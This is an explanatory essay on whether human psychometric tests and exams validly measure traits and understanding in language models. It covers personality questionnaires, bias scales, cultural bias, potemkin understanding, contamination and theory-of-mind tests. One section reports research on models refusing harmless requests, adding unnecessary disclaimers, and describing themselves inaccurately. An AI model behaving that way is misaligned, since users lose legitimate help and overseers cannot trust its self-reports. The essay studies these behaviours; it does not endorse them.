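1. The items and scoring of a human test depend on an equation that its developers fitted to a particular human population.
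2. Scores from another group show the same trait only if the equation also holds for that group.
3. Language models do not belong to the original population, and the traits themselves are abstractions from human life, which involves a body and a society.
4. Researchers who give human tests to models usually don't check whether the equation holds, and where researchers have checked, it has often failed.
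5. A model's score on a human test is therefore not enough to show that the model has the human trait.

The premises support this conclusion well, but they don't show that the trait is absent. Sühr and colleagues accept that nobody can prove models lack personality. A test could also turn out to work for a group it wasn't designed for. The third premise matters more for some traits than for others. Anxiety in people involves feelings and a racing heart, so it is unclear what an anxiety score would mean for a model. Multiplying three-digit numbers is much easier to define without referring to a body.

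### Personality questionnaires

Researchers have mostly checked whether a human test measures the same thing in a model by using questionnaires on the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and open-mindedness. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) suggests that such tests could show safety testers where to look if a hidden tendency, such as a dark personality pattern, makes harmful answers more likely.

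A human-looking average on a personality questionnaire proves very little, because a program that ignores the questions can get one. Many items are reverse-keyed, so agreeing with "I am introverted" counts against extraversion. On a five-point scale, the scorer subtracts these answers from 6. A program that always answers 5 therefore gets 5 on ordinary items and 1 on reverse-keyed ones, which averages 3 if there are equally many of each. Always answering 4 gives 4 and 2, which also averages 3. In one human sample that Sühr and colleagues cite, the averages for the five traits were between 2.89 and 3.66, so a 3 is unremarkable.

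Sühr and colleagues borrow a principle from the psychologist Paul Meehl, who held that a theory should face tests it is likely to fail if it is wrong. Comparing the average scores of models and people is not such a test of the claim that models have human personalities. If the averages match, they seem to confirm the claim, and if they differ, researchers can say that the model has a different personality.

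The pattern of answers is a harder test of whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in a model. Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) compared three models with about a million people who had filled in a 50-item questionnaire online, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. They reversed the answers to the reverse-keyed items, then subtracted the average for those items from the average for the ordinary ones. Someone who answers consistently gets about zero, and someone who strongly agrees with everything gets 4. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 got 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 got 1.5. The two weaker models tended to agree both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted, to a degree very rare in people. GPT-4's tendency to agree was stronger than that of 89% of people, which is unusual but within the human range.

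In the same study, the models answered a second questionnaire as 100 invented characters, to create differences like those between people. In human data, the items for each of the five traits form a distinct group, but none of the models reproduced these groups. Yet Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently a scale's items vary together, was higher for GPT-4 (0.92) and Llama 2 (0.94) than for people (0.87) when the models could see their earlier answers. A habit such as agreeing with everything that sounds pleasant can make items vary together, just as a trait can.

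The study's formal measures of fit are less conclusive. A statistical model with five traits fitted GPT-4's answers poorly, scoring 0.58 on an index where 0.95 is acceptable, but it also fitted people's answers to a similar questionnaire poorly, scoring 0.71.

In their later paper, Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 the second questionnaire 100 times without characters and estimated the loadings in the item equation. They report the results for one item, "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which should depend on open-mindedness and little else:

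| Trait | Loading in 470 people | Loading in 100 runs of GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-mindedness | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.04 | −0.21 |
| Extraversion | 0.09 | −0.11 |
| Agreeableness | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| Neuroticism | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Squaring each loading gives the share of variation in answers that the trait explains. Open-mindedness explains 36% of the variation among people but only about 6% among GPT-4 runs, so even metric invariance fails for this item.

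This comparison shows that the human equation does not describe repeated runs of GPT-4, but it is weaker evidence about differences between models. If one person took the questionnaire 100 times, her answers would vary with mood and attention. The five traits might not appear in those answers either, because they describe how people differ from one another. The researchers had to leave out 18 of the 60 items because GPT-4 gave each of them the same answer in every run. Both studies used models from 2023, so they do not show how current models would answer.

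### Sexism, racism and morality

A questionnaire could still be useful if it predicted how models behave, even if the human equation fails for them. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, tested this with 17 models, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Gemini. They paired three established human questionnaires with realistic tasks that users might give a model.

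| Questionnaire | Task | Measure of behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 items) | write reference letters for 24 women and 24 men | gender-stereotyped words |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 items) | recommend neighbourhoods in ten US cities | how much better-off the areas suggested to white users are than those suggested to Black users |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items) | advise on 227 dilemmas | how often the advice favours care, fairness, loyalty, authority or purity |

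The models' answers were only moderately stable. When Jung and colleagues reworded the items, most models kept their answers about as often as a comparison group of 144 people did. When they reversed the order of the answer options, which should make almost no difference, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire, while the larger Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91%.

Models' scores on the questionnaires correlated with one another roughly as people's do. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism, with a correlation of 0.47. Endorsing authority correlated with benevolent sexism (the view that women are pure and need men's protection) at 0.43, and endorsing fairness correlated with hostile sexism at −0.37. But with only 17 models, a correlation of 0.47 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.8. Training could also produce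 the correlation between sexism and racism without any underlying attitude, if some developers taught their models more thoroughly than others to reject offensive statements of every kind.

The questionnaires did not predict the models' behaviour. Morality scores had weakly positive or negative correlations with the models' advice. The correlations for sexism and racism were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers tended to show more bias in the letters and recommendations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored low on sexism but wrote the most stereotyped letters of the 16 models compared (Jung and colleagues left out one other model that did not follow the task instructions). In people, earlier studies have linked higher sexism scores to harsher judgements of female job applicants.

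The measures of behaviour have weaknesses too. The list of stereotypically female words used to score the letters includes "her" and "him" but not "his", so ordinary grammar can make a letter about a woman look more stereotyped. The models' sexism scores on this task were also close together, which makes their ranking uncertain. The housing results varied much more, but they may partly reflect how much each model knows about Chicago, since a model that knows little about the city can't easily steer people by race even if it is biased. The gap between the areas suggested to white and Black users rose from 0.86 for the smallest Qwen 2.5 model to 3.21 for the largest.

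These problems leave the exact strength of the negative correlations in doubt, but they give no reason to trust the questionnaires. A developer who used the racism questionnaire to choose the safest model would have had no good reason to expect fairer housing advice from it. Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions about race or gender trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not.

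### Which people the test describes

A test doesn't always work the same way across human cultures, which is a problem for comparisons that treat "people" as a single group. In the triad task, people see three things, such as shampoo, hair and beard, and choose the two that belong together. Hair and beard belong to the same category, while shampoo and hair are used together. Neither answer is wrong, but people in Western, rich and industrialised societies are more likely to choose by category, and people elsewhere are more likely to choose by relationship.

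In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) gave one of OpenAI's GPT models sets of three items, asked which two belonged together, and compared its answers with those of 31 human populations. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. On survey questions about values and society, the model resembled a country's people less the more culturally distant that country was from the United States, with a correlation of −0.70 across 49 countries. A researcher with a Dutch sample would therefore have found the model more human-like than a researcher with an Ethiopian sample.

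*Stop Using Culturally Biased Human Cognitive Benchmarks to Evaluate LLMs*, a 2026 position paper, objects to tests of whether models represent concepts as people do. It argues that these tests come from narrow, typically Western populations, although culture affects both what people think about and how they think. Models learn from text in many languages, so there is no reason to expect them to match one group. The tests also assume stable mental structures, but models' answers can shift with small changes in the prompt. The paper attributes contradictory findings across studies to these problems.

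This objection is strongest for tasks like the triads, where people can reasonably differ, and gives little reason to doubt a test of arithmetic. Atari and colleagues' results also suggest that training on text from around the world does not produce a global average, at least in the model they tested. A mismatch with one group can therefore help show whose writing shaped the model, even if it is not a sign of poor understanding.

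People's results on the same test can differ by language. *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?* (2026) tested how 320 native speakers of English or Chinese use words like "this" and "that". English speakers clearly separated near from far but had trouble taking another person's perspective, while Chinese speakers changed perspective easily but were less strict about distance. Five language models showed no such difference between the two languages. Averaging the two human groups would have hidden the models' failure and described neither group well.

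On questionnaires, a model's results may vary more between languages than a person's. According to *AIPsychoBench* (2025), a set of psychological scales in eight languages, people who speak several languages usually get consistent results on the same scale in each. A model's results depend on its training text in each language, so a single personality score for a model may apply only to the language of the test.

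### Exams as samples of tasks

One reply to the critics is that an exam can be useful without measuring a trait. A cost-of-living index adds up the prices of rent, bread and train tickets, and it would be useful even if those prices had no common cause. Sühr and colleagues call this kind of score formative because the items make up the quantity, whereas in the item equation the trait produces the answers. A law exam could be formative too. If its questions are a fair sample of a certain kind of legal problem, a model's score estimates how many other such problems it would solve, whether or not it solves them as a lawyer would.

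Under this reply, scores can still support claims about similar questions, but not claims about an ability. Someone must also decide how much each subject should count. MMLU has 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry, so law counts almost six times as much in a simple average. Improving a model by ten percentage points in law adds about 176 correct answers, while the same improvement in chemistry adds about 30. That weighting may suit a law firm, but Sühr and colleagues find it absurd to say that a model trained on law has gained more general intelligence than one trained on chemistry.

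### Rankings without a human scale

Benchmarks can also rank models without measuring any human trait. Sühr and colleagues accept this, and cite the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who argues that shared benchmarks have driven progress because researchers may use any method that improves the score. The best evidence comes from image recognition, where researchers rebuilt the test sets of two well-known benchmarks with new pictures. Accuracy changed considerably, but the models' ranking stayed much the same.

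Models can keep the same order from one test to another while their ranking relative to people changes. Suppose two models score 94% and 90% on an old test and 84% and 79% on a new version, while people score 88% on both. The first model is ahead of the second each time, but people move from last place to first. Sühr and colleagues point out that even the order of models is less reliable when the models have learned from different data. People and language models also learn from very different experience. A leaderboard may therefore be a good guide to which model to buy even if its comparison with people is misleading.

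### What counts as a population of models

Another reply is that nobody can properly test for measurement invariance, because the test needs a population of models and researchers don't agree on what counts as one. Some treat each model as an individual, as in the earlier searches for a general factor. Others treat one model as a population and draw "individuals" from it by running it repeatedly or giving it different characters. The results may then depend on which characters the researchers chose.

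Researchers who treat models as individuals still have to decide how to sample them. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard listed about 4,500 models, but many were variants of a few originals. A thousand versions of Llama provide far less independent information than a thousand people. It is also unclear whether a specialised coding model or a model from two years ago belongs in the same population as a current general chatbot.

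This is a fair criticism of the loading comparison, which depends on treating runs of GPT-4 as a population, a choice that Sühr and colleagues acknowledge is open to dispute. But the same uncertainty prevents anyone from showing that a human test works for models, so it can't support the claim that a model has a human trait. Jung and colleagues avoided factor analysis for this reason and compared test scores with behaviour instead. That check also depends on which models are included, but a company choosing among five models can run it on those five.

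### Tests made for AI systems

Sühr and colleagues conclude that researchers should develop tests for AI systems from scratch. Researchers would first identify the traits on which models differ, which may not include human traits such as anxiety, and then write and calibrate items for them. The failure of human tests does not by itself show that new tests are needed, since researchers could also adapt a human test and check it again, or study behaviour without any trait in mind. But developing new tests does avoid assuming that models vary in the same ways as people.

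*The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) provides some early evidence from an experiment with conversational agents. A questionnaire made for artificial personality produced interpretable groups of items, but a short human Big Five questionnaire did not and had low reliability. Interpretable groups show only that answers go together, not that those answers predict anything else.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) tests whether a questionnaire written for language models predicts their behaviour. Contreras wrote 300 items about things models are known to do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers, and gave each item to 25 models 30 times. The answers formed five groups, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, boldness, guardedness and verbosity. The same groups appeared when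 Contreras split the data in half, and the items within each group were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.93 or more).

The models also answered 20 ordinary user requests, five times each. People rated 300 of these answers on the same five traits. A panel made up of three of the 25 models also rated the answers, but no panel member rated models from its own developer:

| Trait | Correlation of self-description with people's ratings | Correlation of people's ratings with the panel's |
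|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and the panel broadly agreed about which models were cautious, but the models' self-descriptions didn't predict these judgments. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Random error in the ratings can't explain the low average correlation between self-descriptions and ratings, because the ratings were reliable enough to allow correlations of at least 0.55. The correlation was highest for verbosity, but even that result is uncertain with only 25 models, and self-described verbosity hardly correlated with the number of words a model wrote (0.12).

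This result weakens a common explanation that human questionnaires fail on models because they ask about the wrong traits. Contreras asked about traits chosen for models and found much the same gap. The problem may be asking models to describe themselves, since training can shape those descriptions without making the behaviour match. Answering a questionnaire may also be too unlike ordinary conversation. When Contreras asked about the same tendencies through short scenarios, the models' ranking was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements.

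A test for AI systems could count a model's refusals across a broad sample of harmless requests instead of relying on the model's description of itself. Researchers also have an advantage over psychologists, because they can change a model and see what happens to its score. They could train one copy to be more cautious, leave another alone, and check whether the caution score rises while the other scores stay the same. Sühr and colleagues favour a definition of validity that requires this kind of causal link between trait and score, which is very hard to demonstrate in people.

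A calibration based on this year's models may not hold for next year's, and once a test is public, developers can train on its items. Tests made for AI systems also do not show how models compare with people, which is the purpose of a human baseline. A score for unnecessary disclaimers may be excellent for comparing two chatbots, but there are no human scores to compare it with. To create them, researchers would have to give people the same test and show that it measures the same thing in people as in models.

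## Why exams reveal misunderstanding in people, and whether they do in models

A few good exam questions usually show whether a pupil has understood a topic, because pupils who haven't tend to make mistakes the teacher has seen before. For example, a pupil who adds fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms will write that ½ + ⅓ = 2/5, so a single question exposes the mistake. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) turns this observation into a formal account of why exams work on people, and argues that the same exams can fail on language models.

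### How two questions can settle what someone understands

Mancoridis and colleagues treat a concept as a rule for sorting things. Someone who understands what a haiku is can sort any poem into haikus and other poems. In their notation, X is the set of all texts relevant to the concept, including poems and proposed definitions. An interpretation is a function f that gives each text x the value 1 if it is valid and 0 if it isn't. One interpretation, f\*, is correct. F_h is the set of interpretations that people actually hold, including f\* and the usual misunderstandings. A keystone set S is a group of texts for which the following is true, and from which nobody could remove a text without making it false:

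if f is in F_h and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S, then f = f\*

A person who judges every text in S correctly must therefore have the right concept, because no human misunderstanding would produce the same answers.

Take the usual schoolroom rule that a haiku has three lines of five, seven and five syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues give the example of someone who believes the pattern is 5-8-5. Suppose there are only two other human misunderstandings, and three poems to judge:

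| Interpretation | Poem A (5-7-5) | Poem B (6-6-5) | Poem C (4-6-4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-7-5 (correct) | haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |
| 5-8-5 | not a haiku | not a haiku | not a haiku |
| any three short lines | haiku | haiku | haiku |
| 17 syllables over three lines | haiku | haiku | not a haiku |

Only someone with the correct interpretation accepts A and rejects B, so these two poems form a keystone set. Neither poem is enough alone, since accepting A is compatible with three of the interpretations and rejecting B is compatible with two. Poem C adds nothing once A and B are in the test.

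Two questions are enough here only because the table has four rows. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, ways to sort 20 poems into haikus and other poems, and 262,144 of them give the right answers for A and B. People use hardly any of these interpretations, but a model might use one that no person would. For example, a model that accepts 5-7-5 poems unless they mention a number would judge A and B correctly but reject a valid haiku about three crows.

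Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of the Potemkin legend. A model has it if f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in a keystone set but f ≠ f\*. Each text that such a model misjudges is a "potemkin". Human exams are valid tests of models when F_l, the set of interpretations that models can hold, equals F_h, the set that people can hold. They would also be valid if models had only some of the human misunderstandings and none of their own.

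Mancoridis and colleagues accept that a model's exam score still predicts its score on similar questions. But the score may not support a claim about the model's ability, because that claim assumes the exam shows what a test-taker can do with the concept elsewhere.

### Defining a concept and using it

To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts: 12 literary techniques, nine ideas from game theory and 11 psychological biases. They used a correct definition as the keystone, assuming that a person who can clearly define a haiku knows what one is. The researchers graded each model's definition of each concept themselves and marked 94.2% as correct.

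The models then had to use the concepts. In the classification task, they decided whether an example fit the concept, such as whether two words form a slant rhyme (a near rhyme). In the generation task, they wrote an example under extra conditions, such as including dialogue and the word "gravity". In the editing task, they changed an example so that it did or didn't fit the concept. GPT-4o, for example, correctly explained that the first and third lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme. But when it had to complete a poem whose first line ended in "out", it ended the third line with "soft". When asked separately, it answered that the two words don't rhyme.

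The potemkin rate is the share of such tasks a model gets wrong among the concepts it defined correctly. The published rates are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for generating and 0.40 for editing, but the first is on a different scale. Guessing gets half of the two-choice classification questions wrong, and Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that 1 would stand for guessing. A rate of 0.55 therefore means that 27.5% of the answers were wrong. (The conference version prints 0.44 for this figure, although the seven models' rates in the same table average 0.55.)

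The LessWrong essay *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper* criticises the doubling as confusing and mistakenly halves all three rates to undo it, when only the classification rate had been doubled. Gemini 2.0 has a rate of 1.00 for generating game-theory examples, with a standard error of zero, which means it failed every one. Models did get about 40% of the generating and editing tasks wrong.

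Averaging the seven models within each field shows how much the result depends on the task:

| Field | Classifying: wrong | Generating: wrong | Editing: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literary techniques | 27% | 40% | 34% |
| Game theory | 21% | 71% | 42% |
| Psychological biases | 35% | 16% | 29% |

In game theory, the models were quite good at recognising examples and very bad at producing them. But producing one could mean filling a three-by-three payoff table with numbers that are all different and give a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (those where no player can gain without another losing). Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make an arithmetic mistake or forget a condition.

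The pattern is reversed for psychological biases. Models usually wrote acceptable examples but often disagreed with the labels when classifying posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. The correct label was the majority view of three psychologists on whether the writer showed a bias such as "naive cynicism". A model could understand the bias and still disagree about the post, as a fourth psychologist might. Some of the failures are therefore weak evidence about whether a model grasps the concept, though the rhyme example is hard to explain this way.

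### Letting the model mark its own work

The second procedure needs no expert labels. Mancoridis and colleagues asked nine models to write examples and non-examples of the same 32 concepts, then asked each model in a separate request whether what it had written was an example. The two answers conflicted in 11% of cases on average, reported as an incoherence score of 0.22, which is double the rate. The rate was 32% for GPT-4o but below 2% for o3-mini, a reasoning model.

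They then extended the idea to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. When a model answered a question correctly, it had to write five related questions, answer them, and produce a version of each answer with a subtle error. The same model then graded the answers without being told where they came from. Each unexpected grade counted as a potemkin. Overall, 31% of grades were unexpected, ranging from 18% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 43% for Gemini 2.0. Doubling the overall figure gives a potemkin rate of 0.62.

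Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the rejection was wrong, so the model has made a mistake about the concept. The procedure misses every case in which a model gives a wrong answer and then approves it. But some unexpected grades don't show a mistake about the concept. The grading instructions required completely correct reasoning, so a strict grader might reject a right answer because of one careless sentence. A model might also fail to introduce a real error when asked to, and then correctly approve the answer. Even without these cases, the doubled figure of 0.62 would not be a lower bound on the share of mistakes, because only the undoubled 31% counts actual disagreements.

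The two measures also rank models differently. According to the LessWrong essay, reasoning models contradicted themselves less about their own examples but did no better on the MMLU procedure, where o3-mini's rate was 33%, worse than GPT-4o's 23%. If both procedures measured the same defect in understanding, it would be odd for o3-mini to rank far ahead of GPT-4o on one and behind it on the other.

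### Whether a definition is a good keystone

The LessWrong essay's main objection is that students often memorise definitions without being able to apply them. If so, a definition is not a keystone even for people, and a model that defines a concept and then misuses it is making a mistake that people often make too. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipate this. They accept that a student who can state the quadratic formula may not understand it until she has applied it a few times. In the conference version, the person they use to illustrate convincing understanding defines a haiku and also gives a few examples.

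They therefore tried larger keystones, which required a correct definition and up to four correct classifications. They counted a concept as understood if the model then got ten more classification questions right. The share of concepts that passed rose from 0.19 with the definition alone to 0.40 with four classifications. This is still low, but the standard is demanding. A test-taker who gets each question right 91% of the time, independently of the others, would get all ten right only about 40% of the time.

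The objection doesn't defeat the framework if memorising without understanding is rare enough. Suppose half of a class understands haikus and can define them, and 2% of the other half can recite the definition anyway. Then about 98% of those who give a correct definition understand it, since 0.50 / (0.50 + 0.50 × 0.02) ≈ 0.98. If 60% of the other half could recite it, the share would fall to 62.5%. A keystone's value therefore depends on how often test-takers pass it without understanding, which may happen far more often with models than with people. The definition of a haiku appears in many training documents, so a model can reproduce it without understanding it.

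Tests that use definitions can also make a model seem to understand less than it does. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes accepted definitions with an essential part missing. One definition described backup components as idle "until a failure occurs" without saying which component fails. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 supplied the missing part and then marked the definition as correct. In 78 cases, both of these reasoning models accepted a faulty definition that at least one simpler model rejected. A knowledgeable person reading quickly might well fill in the missing part too, so failing this kind of test is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

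### The missing human results

Mancoridis and colleagues never gave their tasks to people. They list mistakes they think no one who understood the concept would make, and many of the examples are convincing. But these examples can't show how often people who define Pareto optimality correctly fail to build a table with exactly three Pareto-optimal outcomes. If economics students failed half the time, a model's 40% failure rate would be unremarkable. The experiment supports the claim that models often define concepts they can't reliably use, but it doesn't test the paper's central claim, that this gap is unlike anything in people.

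In *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, Cui, Do and Sachan (2026) took 18,066 students' answers to a bank of 4,118 school mathematics questions and gave the same questions to eight models. They used New York State's curriculum to help identify each question's prerequisites, which are other questions that test skills it relies on. Someone who has mastered a question should also get its prerequisites right, so the researchers counted how many correct answers came with correct answers to every prerequisite.

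| Test-taker | Questions answered correctly | Correct answers with every prerequisite right |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 79.6% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 92.5% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0% | 31.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 85.0% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.1% | 27.3% |

Three of these four models got more questions right than the students did, but they were much less likely to have all the prerequisites for the questions they got right. The keystone argument predicts this pattern. Success on an advanced question is good evidence that a person knows the basics, but weaker evidence that one of these models does.

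The size of the gap is less certain. Each question has about 16 prerequisites on average, and the models answered every question in the bank, whereas the student records cover only the questions each student attempted. If the calculation leaves out prerequisites a student never tried, students had fewer chances to get one wrong and lose a perfect record. The number of prerequisites clearly matters. When Cui and colleagues repeated the analysis on questions whose skill labels they had checked by hand, the average fell to about eight, and the share of perfect records rose to 81.6% for students and 55.7% for the best model. The gap remained, so bad labels are unlikely to have created it, but a fair estimate of its size would compare students and models on the same prerequisites.

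### What has changed since 2025

In July 2025, Mancoridis and colleagues presented results for models released in 2024 and early 2025. Nobody appears to have repeated either procedure on the leading models of 2026, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current systems fail. DeepSeek-R1, the only reasoning model among the seven, got 9% of the game-theory classifications wrong but tied for the worst result on editing, so reasoning at length apparently helped with some uses of a concept and not with others.

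There is some evidence that the same type of error persists. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on problems set in worlds with altered physical laws. In one group of problems, the models typically failed by naming the new law correctly, an exponential decay per second, and then calculating the answer with a formula from ordinary physics. This resembles a potemkin, since the model states the rule but doesn't follow it. A physics student with years of practice in the real laws might make the same mistake. The problems are far harder than finding a rhyme for "out", which suggests that researchers now need harder problems to find such errors.

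### Accuracy that depends on how probable the answer is

The way models are trained can also make them err differently from people. A model learns to predict text, so it gets much more practice at producing common sentences than rare ones. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy and colleagues predicted that this imbalance would affect accuracy even on tasks where the probability of the text should make no difference. One such task is decoding a shift cipher, in which every letter moves the same number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "cat" becomes "dbu". The decoding procedure is the same for any message, but the models they tested did better when the answer was probable text.

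For example, suppose a model's imperfect reading of the letters favours the right message over a more ordinary one by 20 to 1, but the ordinary message is 50 times as common in text. The combined odds are then 5 to 2 in favour of the ordinary message, so the model will probably write that one.

The effect also appeared in o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 decoded 92% of shift ciphers when the answers were most probable and 47% when they were least probable. It also produced more text while working on improbable answers, which suggests it found them harder. If a test had used only ordinary sentences, o1 would have seemed to have nearly mastered the cipher, even though it failed on about half of the least probable ones.

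People make this kind of mistake too. A proofreader often sees the expected word instead of the printed one, and a codebreaker guesses words from context. But a person who has learned the cipher can decode a message letter by letter, and a teacher would be unlikely to vary how ordinary the messages are, because pupils' misunderstandings don't depend on that. The figures for o1 are two years old. Newer models may make too few mistakes on simple ciphers to show the effect, in which case researchers would have to look for it in tasks where the models still make mistakes.

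### Stories about what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. Psychologists often test it in children with false-belief stories. In a typical story, a bag of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and the child must say what someone who has only seen the label thinks is inside. In 2024 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that GPT-4 solved 75% of 40 such tasks, about as many as six-year-olds do.

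By then, the cognitive scientist Tomer Ullman had already shown that small changes could make an earlier model, GPT-3.5, fail. In one version he made the bag transparent, so the popcorn was visible. The model still answered that the character believed the bag held chocolate. Romero and colleagues cite later work by Natalie Shapira and others as evidence that models relied on shallow rules of thumb in such stories. A rule like "people believe the label" gives the right answer in the standard story but the wrong one when the bag is transparent. Few people would hold that rule, so someone writing a test for people has no reason to include the transparent bag.

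Kosinski's published version partly addressed the criticism. In it, a model passed a task only if it also handled closely matched stories in which the character knew the truth, along with reversed versions of each, eight stories in all. A model that always expects a false belief would fail. Another 2024 study, by James Strachan and colleagues, compared models with 1,907 people on several kinds of test. GPT-4 matched or exceeded people on false beliefs but did worse at recognising a faux pas. Further questions suggested that it could infer what the speaker probably didn't know but tended not to commit to that answer. In that case, the low score understated what the model could work out. Errors unlike a person's can therefore make a model seem less able than it is, as well as more able.

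More recent work separates identifying what someone believes from using that to predict or judge their behaviour. Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026), in *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, tested three fairly small models with freely available weights. Suppose a shopper picks up a sealed packet of mouldy crisps. One kind of question asks whether she knows about the mould, another what she will do next, and a third whether her behaviour is reasonable. On stories with these three kinds of question, Llama 3.1 8B got 99.4% of the first kind right, 28.9% of the second and 26.2% of the third. Its overall score of 51.5% looks like guessing, but it is far from the model's score on any of the three kinds.

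The questions had two options, so a score of 28.9% is much worse than guessing. The model usually chose the wrong behaviour, perhaps because it predicted what someone who knew about the mould would do. When the prompt reminded it of the character's mental state, its accuracy at predicting behaviour rose to 63.2%, so it could evidently make some use of the belief. Solved examples raised its accuracy at predicting behaviour to 66.0% but lowered its accuracy at judging behaviour to 14.0%. These are small models, and the largest commercial systems may show a much narrower gap. For the models in the study, though, the ability to name a character's belief was clearly a poor guide to whether they could predict what the character would do.

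### When the test is in the training data

Exams also depend on candidates not having seen the questions. Schools guard exam papers for this reason, and a pupil who gets hold of one still has to memorise it. A language model learns from a large share of the public internet, which may include the benchmark's questions and answers, a problem called contamination. As Mitchell explains in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, outsiders often can't check for it, because companies such as OpenAI have not disclosed what their most advanced models learned from.

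The effect on a score is easy to calculate in a simple case. If a model has memorised a share *c* of the questions and would answer a share *a* of new ones correctly, its score is

score = c + (1 − c) × a

If a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a test's questions and would get 60% of new questions right, it would score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60, or 72%. It would appear to beat experts who scored 70% on questions they had never seen, but on new questions it would score ten points lower than they did.

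Even if exact copies of the test questions are removed from its training data, a model can still answer by reusing a pattern of reasoning from the many similar problems it has seen. Mitchell distinguishes this broader reliance on similar items from contamination. People also reuse patterns when they practise past papers, but on a smaller scale. A pupil who has worked through 20 past papers still meets questions that she can answer only by understanding the topic, whereas a model may have seen close variants of nearly everything an examiner is likely to ask.

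Contamination also offers a simpler explanation of the potemkin results. The models defined well-known concepts, which textbooks define in almost the same words. Many of the examples they had to classify were new, including some poems that Mancoridis and colleagues took from competitions held after the models' training ended. The models may have done better on definitions partly because the definitions were more familiar, without holding any strange interpretation of the concept. A test with unfamiliar concepts to define and well-known examples to classify could separate these explanations.

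Researchers can look for memorised patterns by changing a familiar item. *CORE* (2025) describes a model that recited a theorem correctly but misjudged a problem in which the numerator and denominator were swapped, because it followed its usual line of reasoning. The transparent bag and the altered laws of physics are also changes to familiar items. A fall in accuracy does not prove memorisation, because the change may also have made the item harder, so people should answer both versions as well. If a model falls from 95% to 80% and people who have never seen either version fall from 85% to 78%, then seven of the model's 15 points may reflect a harder question, and the other eight need another explanation.

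### Errors that people and models share

Models' mistakes still seem related to people's. In the addition, anagram and software tasks described earlier, what was harder for people was generally harder for models too, which we would not expect if models' misunderstandings were completely different from people's.

A person's and a model's errors can correlate without coming from the same misunderstanding. Suppose half of a test's questions are easy and half are hard, and a person and a model each get 95% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones right, so both score 75%. If their mistakes are independent within each half, they will both get the same question wrong about 10% of the time, compared with 6% if their errors were unrelated across the whole test. Their errors correlate at about 0.2, entirely because some questions are harder than others. Among the hard questions, knowing which ones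 the person missed doesn't help predict which ones the model missed.

Cui and colleagues measured, question by question, how far a weaker test-taker's correct answers are a subset of a stronger one's. On their scale, 0 is what chance would produce and 1 means that the stronger test-taker got everything right that the weaker one did. If one test-taker gets 80 of 100 questions right, another gets 60, and they share 54 correct answers, the raw overlap is 54/60 = 0.90. Chance alone would give 0.80, so the adjusted overlap is (0.90 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.5. On this adjusted scale, weaker and stronger groups of students overlapped nearly perfectly. Students and models overlapped much less, and the stronger models seemed to resemble students less than the weaker ones did. The overlap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 mini was only 0.38.

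The comparison favours the students because each group's result pools many people's answers. Cui and colleagues counted a question as known to a group if more than half of the group's answers were right, which removes most individual slips and lucky guesses. Each model's result came from its own answers alone, so its slips remained. Individual students would certainly overlap less than the groups do, and might overlap no more than the models. The evidence therefore supports the view that models and people both do worse on harder questions, but gives little reason to think they miss the same questions once difficulty is accounted for.

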